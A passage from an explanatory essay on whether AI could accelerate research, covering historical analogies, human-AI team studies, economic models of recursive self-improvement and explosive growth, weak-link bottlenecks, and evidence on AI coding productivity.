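Horses had very little other work to move on to, because farmers and carriers valued them almost entirely for their pulling power and they could not retrain. The farm workers whom tractors displaced could learn factory or office jobs, many of which had not existed when they were born. Horses also had no part in designing the Farmall tractor or in deciding what farms should grow on the land that had fed them. If AI could learn new work as quickly as people can, people's ability to retrain would matter much less. Horses' lack of any role in design or planning would still set them apart from researchers, because they were replaced as a source of power and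 their history contains no evidence about research.

### Chess

Chess is a better test in one respect, since it involves thought. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed people, computers and any combination of the two. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these in 2005, against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than skill at chess. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and which lines to make it examine more deeply.

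Many writers took this as a model for the future of work, but the advantage did not last. In a freestyle event in 2014, teams that included people won 53 games and computers alone won 42, though these totals depend on how many of each took part. Chess programs have become far stronger since then. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. We would expect this if people had little left to add, but also if chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case nobody could add anything.

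Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people and an AI system did alone and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

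The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73, but together they reached only 69. People nearly always had the final say, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

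Most of these experiments predate today's AI systems, but a later one with a language model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. In a clinic, though, somebody would first have to examine the patient and decide which facts to include in the written case.

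If AI systems became better than people at judging results, giving a human reviewer the last word on a research project could make the work worse. People might still keep that role for safety or accountability.

The averages apply less well to research as a whole. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. In tasks where they had to create something, combinations of people and AI did better than either alone by 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, although most laboratories would use AI this way. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that neither people nor AI could do alone, and much of today's research may consist of such tasks.

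Over several centuries, chess players built up something like a body of research on how to open a game, with each generation testing and correcting the work of the last. Computers now find many of the new ideas. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself. Within hours it was stronger than one of the best existing programs, and grandmasters later studied its games.

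AlphaZero could do this because the rules of chess never change and every game ends with a clear result. It could play millions of games without anything from the outside world. Researchers in a battery laboratory have to wait for cells to charge, may not know whether a surprising result is real, and have to decide which question to spend the next year on. People also set AlphaZero's goal and invented its learning method.

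An economy can stop needing an input it has relied on for thousands of years, as happened with the horse. But people invented the tractor, the steam engine and the chess program, and none of these replaced inventors.

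## Could AI research on AI accelerate without more human researchers?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

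Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described a less demanding scenario in his 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century". AI systems would do all the work that humans do to advance science and technology, but would not need to match people at anything else. Because companies could copy these systems, he thought discoveries might come dramatically faster, including discoveries that made it cheaper to run more copies.

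Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, even if machines do all the research. Suppose AI systems improve their own algorithms on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, the first might take one year, the second two and the third four. Progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back. If each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and the first again takes a year, the second takes about eight months, the third six and the fourth four. Even an endless series of such doublings would take less than three and a half years in total.

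Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out which of these cases is closer to the truth. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which its capabilities improve ever faster without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others use it for full automation.

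This definition requires only that human labour stop growing. A company could meet it with a thousand human researchers and still need all of them, so research could accelerate while AI is extending human research.

### Following an improvement round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. By 2026, training a model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about one seven-hundredth of the computing power it originally did. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help find better algorithms.

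Existing algorithms can also make the next ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. The exponent φ in the research production function measures this effect, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency, through both routes together, speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by more than 1 per cent:

φ + (λ × e × c) > 1

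Here c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and e is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives a product of three terms:

λ ÷ (1 − φ) × e × c > 1

The first term is the return to research. Economists put this ratio at about one third for the whole economy and 5 for computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI algorithms. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and they assume that research effort triples too, because the leading companies' staff has been growing two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

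The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In these units c is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The middle term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. For the product to exceed 1, each point must increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

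Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured such a gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and in one influential trial it slowed them down. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

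Even feedback of this strength would more than double the gains human researchers make. If they find an extra 1 per cent of algorithmic efficiency, better AI eventually adds another 0.6 per cent, that gain adds 0.36 per cent, and so on, up to a total of 2.5 per cent. But each addition is smaller than the last, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

### How far to trust the 0.6

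Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, their employer, which tests what AI systems can do. They consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It covers only engineering, which is one part of research. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain does not correspond exactly to the 16 points.

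The return to research is uncertain too. Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. The table repeats the calculation with these figures and with results from a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Every calculation assumes that research effort triples each year.

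| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Product if AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the highest estimates together take the product above 1. It was therefore probably below 1 on average between early 2025 and spring 2026.

However, the productivity gain per point may have risen over time, which an average would not show. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power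 used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds AI much more useful in research than it did. Research effort may therefore also be growing faster than threefold a year now. If algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems run out of improvements quickly when they work alone. METR gave an AI agent a public challenge in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, according to interviews with them. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one task, but it fits the idea that agents find the easy improvements and then struggle, and a company could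 not overcome that just by running more of them.

The estimate of 6.5 is based on how capability responds to computing power and on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way. That assumption may be wrong, because some algorithmic improvements only help in very large training runs. If most are like this, better algorithms would eventually stop raising capability unless companies also kept adding chips.

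In a small METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the rate of combined growth in algorithms and computing power would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His forecast concerns automation, which could happen without the rapid acceleration that the study's participants doubted.

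### Better at some things

Even if AI improved itself faster and faster, it might not improve equally at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. Broad capabilities might not accelerate if each gain in algorithmic efficiency improved them less than the previous one did.

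AI research on AI could accelerate without more human researchers because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. A computer can test within minutes whether one program runs faster than another, but a battery laboratory may wait months to learn whether a cell lasts. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might solve old problems in mathematics and advance computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

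Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader progress. An AI system trying to score well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help it in fields where examples are scarce.

The same unevenness could arise within AI research and produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI systems learn to make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Making that stage another hundred times cheaper would save less than $500,000. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI systems could improve the other stage.

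### Chips and money

All this assumes a fixed supply of chips, but revenue from more capable AI can buy more chips, and the AI can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops together. In the model, advances in one research sector make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined effect is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

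*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, estimates that automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough. That is surprisingly low, but a rough calculation using the returns to research given earlier shows how such a figure can arise.

If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1, then a 1 per cent increase in the number of AI workers raises research and production effort by f per cent in every sector. The extra effort in each sector makes it possible to run more AI workers.

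| Where AI does the tasks | Why this leads to more AI workers | Further AI workers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | There is more income to spend on chips | 1 × f |
| Research in the wider economy | Better technology raises income | 0.5 × f |
| Research on chips | Each dollar buys more computing power | 5 × f |
| Research on algorithms | Each chip can run more AI workers | 1 × f |
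| Total | | 7.5 × f |

(The return to research in the wider economy is one third, but it counts as a half because the extra income also pays for buildings and ordinary machines, which raise income again.)

Each addition to the AI workforce leads to a larger one if 7.5 × f is more than 1, which means f must be above about 13 per cent. This shortcut leaves out much of the full model. In the full model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in goods production, while the shortcut gives five times.

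The threshold is much higher in simpler growth models because their machines, like ordinary equipment, do not get steadily cheaper. In Davidson and colleagues' model, a dollar buys more computing power every year, and each unit of computing power does more work.

Chips account for two-thirds of the total in the table, so the result depends heavily on the return to chip research, which may actually be lower than 5. If the return were 1, AI would have to do about 29 per cent of the tasks in every sector.

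The table also helps explain another of Davidson and colleagues' results. If AI did all the research on algorithms and nothing else, the total would be exactly 1, the border between fading and accelerating. If AI also did 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else, the total would rise to about 1.3. When Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation with those shares, output became infinite within six years.

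Growth would speed up even below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. But just above the threshold, explosive growth could take many decades to become dramatic.

The 13 per cent figure assumes that companies can always make up for slow progress in human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. Davidson and colleagues don't believe this is quite true. They regard bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI, but argue that explosive growth could still happen if AI took over further tasks fast enough.

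AI companies pay for most of their computing power with investors' money rather than revenue, so the loop depends on investors' confidence as well as on sales. Local opposition can also stop companies from building data centres even when they have the money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

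### How long each cycle takes

These models assume that improvement is continuous, so that a better algorithm immediately makes its discoverer more capable. In practice, a person or an AI has to find the algorithm, test it, train a new AI model and deploy it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it determines whether capability could approach infinity by a fixed date.

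Suppose each cycle takes a year and squares the system's capability, from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Capability would grow far faster than exponentially. But it would never become infinite, however large the gains, because only a finite number of cycles can happen by any date and each adds a finite amount.

AI research on AI could make unlimited progress in a finite time only if its cycles shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the cycles instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they don't fit into any finite time. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a million take 14, and the total keeps rising without limit. When infinitely many cycles do fit, progress is unlimited even if each cycle adds only the same small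 amount.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the cycles indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this software is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and eventually level off.

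His argument does not imply that rapid progress is unlikely or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord also warns that infinity may mean less than it seems to, depending on how people measure capability. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them could become infinite on a particular date. Measured by reliability, the same system would only have gone from 99.9 per cent to 100. It might still be poor at tasks outside the test.

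Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delays with diminishing returns. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system. σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

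In this model, more researchers or more chips can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI research is accelerating itself. The time an improvement takes to lead to better research limits how fast its effect can grow. If that takes six months and R is 1.5, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how much a company spends.

Burtsev uses simulations to compare how long AI might take to reach broad human competence and how much longer it might take to go far beyond it. He sets the first period at 24 years without feedback, in line with an expert survey. Most of the other values have no direct estimates, and he chose them to illustrate different cases, so the resulting dates are not forecasts.

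| Highest value of R | Years to broad human competence | Further years to far greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Feedback saves more than 20 years in total even when R never gets near 1. In the other three cases, R rises above 1 for a while, then falls as good ideas run short. A new kind of AI could make more good ideas available and start another period of acceleration.

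Several laboratories could also accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement at one laboratory leads to a further 0.6 per cent there and 0.5 per cent at a rival that learns from it, and vice versa. If both improve by 1 per cent, each gains another 1.1 per cent in the next round. Burtsev's open research network, in which an improvement at any laboratory leads to less than one further improvement there, takes 2.8 years to go from human competence to far greater ability, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive laboratories with stronger internal feedback. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 already includes some of this exchange between laboratories, because they estimated the return to research from the progress of the whole industry.

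### Why the models disagree

Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, while Davidson and colleagues find that modest automation could cause explosive growth across the whole economy. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 covers only the feedback loop through algorithms, over roughly the past year and a half, with chips held fixed. Davidson and colleagues' 13 per cent applies to a hypothetical economy in which AI has spread to every sector and also makes chips cheaper.

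The two calculations can be put on the same scale, very roughly. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6, the other loops have to supply the remaining 0.4 for growth to become explosive. Based on the figures in the table of sectors, AI would have to do about 6 per cent of the tasks in chip research, other research and production. A world just short of acceleration on one calculation could therefore be close to explosive growth on the other, if tasks substitute for one another as easily as Davidson and colleagues assume.

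The loops also run at different speeds. A company can try a new algorithm within weeks or months, but a new chip takes years to design and needs a factory to make it. This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration. Their condition is more useful for the next few years, while Davidson and colleagues' condition is more useful for a longer period.

Ord disagrees with both mainly about what an acceleration would prove, and less about whether progress will accelerate. In the equations economists usually use, growth rates that keep rising lead to infinite output by some date. Ord points out that monthly gains of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent could continue in that pattern without output ever becoming infinite. A product above 1 would show that AI was accelerating at the time, but not how long the acceleration would last. To judge that, he wants to know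 how short companies can make each cycle, and he suggests that governments might require them to report its current length.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for more information, including how much the companies spend on human researchers, experiments and running AI for research. One of their easier suggestions is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

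## Would the tasks AI cannot do hold research back?

A research manager with twice the computing power but no more researchers might make hardly any faster progress, because nobody would have time to design the extra experiments. Economists call an essential task like this a weak link. Its slow improvement limits total output, however well people or machines do everything else. For example, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, said in an interview with Persuasion that AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each one would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

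Garicano expects AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but he thinks weak links will keep growth below what many people in Silicon Valley predict. Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues' low threshold for explosive growth depends on an elasticity of 1, and economists who stress weak links think the true figure is well below that.

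### Infinitely good at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper whose numbers may change, ask how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks. The answer depends on s, the share of total costs that those tasks account for, and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

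The formula comes from the same kind of equation as the one for the imaginary laboratory at the start. The equation raises each task's output to the power 1 − 1/σ and adds up the resulting terms. In a competitive market, a task's share of that sum equals its share of costs. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. Perfecting tasks that account for a share s of costs therefore removes that share of the sum and leaves 1 − s. Converting the sum back into output gives the formula.

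Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software would raise output by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider a more dramatic case, in which AI automates half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by just under a fifth. The table gives output as a multiple of its original level.

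| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 per cent of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

These gains are for a case in which the people in the remaining tasks work as before and nobody joins them. In practice, people whose work AI had taken over would look for other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the second case could be as much as 78 per cent instead of 19. Human computers who became programmers are a small example of this.

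The choice of 0.3 rests on indirect evidence. Economists have often estimated how easily capital and labour replace each other, and Jones and Tonetti cite results between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because part of the measured flexibility comes from machines taking over new tasks, whereas σ describes only how well one task can make up for another.

They also point out that computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If more computing could easily make up for a lack of other things, that share should have risen.

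### What automation did after 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to explain past growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the machine costs no more, so the firm gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

By one estimate, machines in American private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs between 1950 and 2023. Capital received 35 per cent of income, so this lead contributed 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 percentage points a year, to total factor productivity growth. That growth was only 1.2 per cent a year, so the combined contribution of all other sources was slightly negative.

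According to Jones and Tonetti, if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have come to cost almost nothing, so further improvement in them would have been nearly worthless, and growth would have depended on the work people still did.

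The calculation requires a measure of how many tasks machines did in each decade, which official statistics don't provide. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

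The result is sensitive to both σ and ChatGPT's estimates. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would have removed 57 per cent of productivity growth, and with σ at 0.5 it would have removed 134 per cent, meaning productivity would have fallen. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The evidence for the size of the 87 per cent figure is thin, so it is best read as an illustration of how weak links work.

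The same history shows people removing weak links one after another. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they did it first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. A shortage of farmhands could limit the harvest in any given year, but over a century farmers found other ways to do the work. Capital can therefore replace labour more easily over long periods than a low σ suggests, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge.

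### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They keep σ at 0.3 and, as in the earlier examples, set λ to 1 and φ to −2.

In their first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or always leave 3 per cent to people.

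In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before about 2060. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth rises for a while and then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

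They regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. The second begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, twice the rate in the first, so its dates are probably too early even if the general pattern is right.

The first is closer to explosive growth than its slow start suggests. In the model, growth eventually becomes explosive if a measure of feedback exceeds 1, and the first simulation has a value of 0.95. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for it:

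feedback ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Based on ChatGPT's answers, the rate is 1.7%, which makes the feedback roughly 1. A rate of 2% would raise the feedback to about 1.1. Growth would still accelerate slowly for decades, but this method cannot reliably measure the small difference that determines its eventual course.

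Both simulations also assume that research needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI takes over research no faster than it takes over farming or retail. This assumption matters more for whether AI will extend human research or replace the researchers, because the results cannot show what would happen if AI systems replaced researchers first.

### Weak links inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to individual fields of research. He finds that AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He calls a field's gains from better AI its "marginal returns to intelligence."

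A simple calculation shows how these three things interact. The table gives total research output, compared with 1 at the start, if AI makes some research tasks 10 times, 100 times or infinitely more productive while people do the rest as before. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is assumed to be 0.5.

| Share of research costs in tasks AI does | AI 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely |
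|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75 per cent | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When AI does half the work, making it ten times better at that half adds only about 9 per cent to research output. When it does 99 per cent of the work, the same improvement multiplies output more than fivefold. Most of the benefit of automating research therefore comes when nearly all of the work is automated, which may never happen.

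This affects how much we can learn from past automation of research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already taken over significant parts of researchers' work without dramatically accelerating science. That supports the view that research tasks are complements. But based on the table, we would expect modest gains at this stage even if AI later took over everything, so slow progress so far does not show that people will always be needed.

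*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the reply to the weak-link argument. In its model, research tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1. Better technology lets each chip do more research, which moves a laboratory to the right in the table, and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which moves it down. If that share kept halving, research output could keep doubling at an elasticity of 0.5, even though human tasks limited it at every moment. Weak links would stop this growth only if AI remained unable to do some essential tasks.

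The tasks that might hold research back differ between fields. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into stages and find that AI helps some more than others. Tools such as AlphaFold help greatly with design, while tools for coming up with questions have subtler effects. Biology has plenty of data for AI to learn from, whereas physics has few of the anomalies that point towards new theories. They describe AI as augmenting scientists, and so extending human research, rather than fully automating science.

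Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. These are Epoch AI's own guesses, and they define abstract reasoning narrowly. They exclude planning a study, for example, though AI systems that can carry out long projects might learn to do that without a body.

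Some steps would still slow medical research even if AI replaced every researcher. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whether a doctor or an AI system runs it.

### Can thinking make up for computing power?

In AI research, computing power for experiments is the bottleneck most likely to remain after AI takes over the human labour. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the shortages that could weaken the feedback loop they measured. More AI researchers might not help much if each had to wait for chips to test an idea. But careful thought might reduce the computing power needed, because good researchers choose more promising experiments and learn more from small ones.

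Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how far computing power and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest the two are substitutes.

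Their first model counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking and computing power replace each other easily. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra thinking adds almost nothing without extra experiments.

The two models give different results because the largest AI models grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but a full-sized experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than researchers' pay. In the first model, companies spent relatively more on something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. In the second, they spent relatively more on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

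The conditions for explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips depend on the choice of model. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers could cause it as long as λ + φ is more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. Existing ideas would then have to make new ones so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could already cause explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

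Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right, and their data are too poor to settle it. They have only 27 observations, one per company per year. For nearly all of these, they had no figure for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The first model's result is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1.

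How much the need for experiments holds research back may depend on how well researchers can extrapolate from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one at full size. The second model holds this ability constant, but AI systems might be better at it than people, in which case better thinking would ease this limit on research.

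### Faster code and slower releases

Weak links are directly observable at software companies, because AI already writes code well and programmers leave a record of each later step. A programmer saves changes as a "commit", then asks colleagues to check and accept them in a "pull request". The company later delivers many accepted changes to users together as a "release".

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

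| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues calculate that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which is lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

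They also checked four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. The figure for lines of code also exaggerates how much AI speeds up even the first step, because a longer program is not necessarily better.

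*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how one software company responded to the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

The number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company handed much of the checking to AI as well. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. People also looked less closely, leaving written comments on 21 per cent of pull requests instead of 39.

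Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would not reveal hidden flaws, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The researchers who studied the company also treat the productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry, because it gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but only by about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

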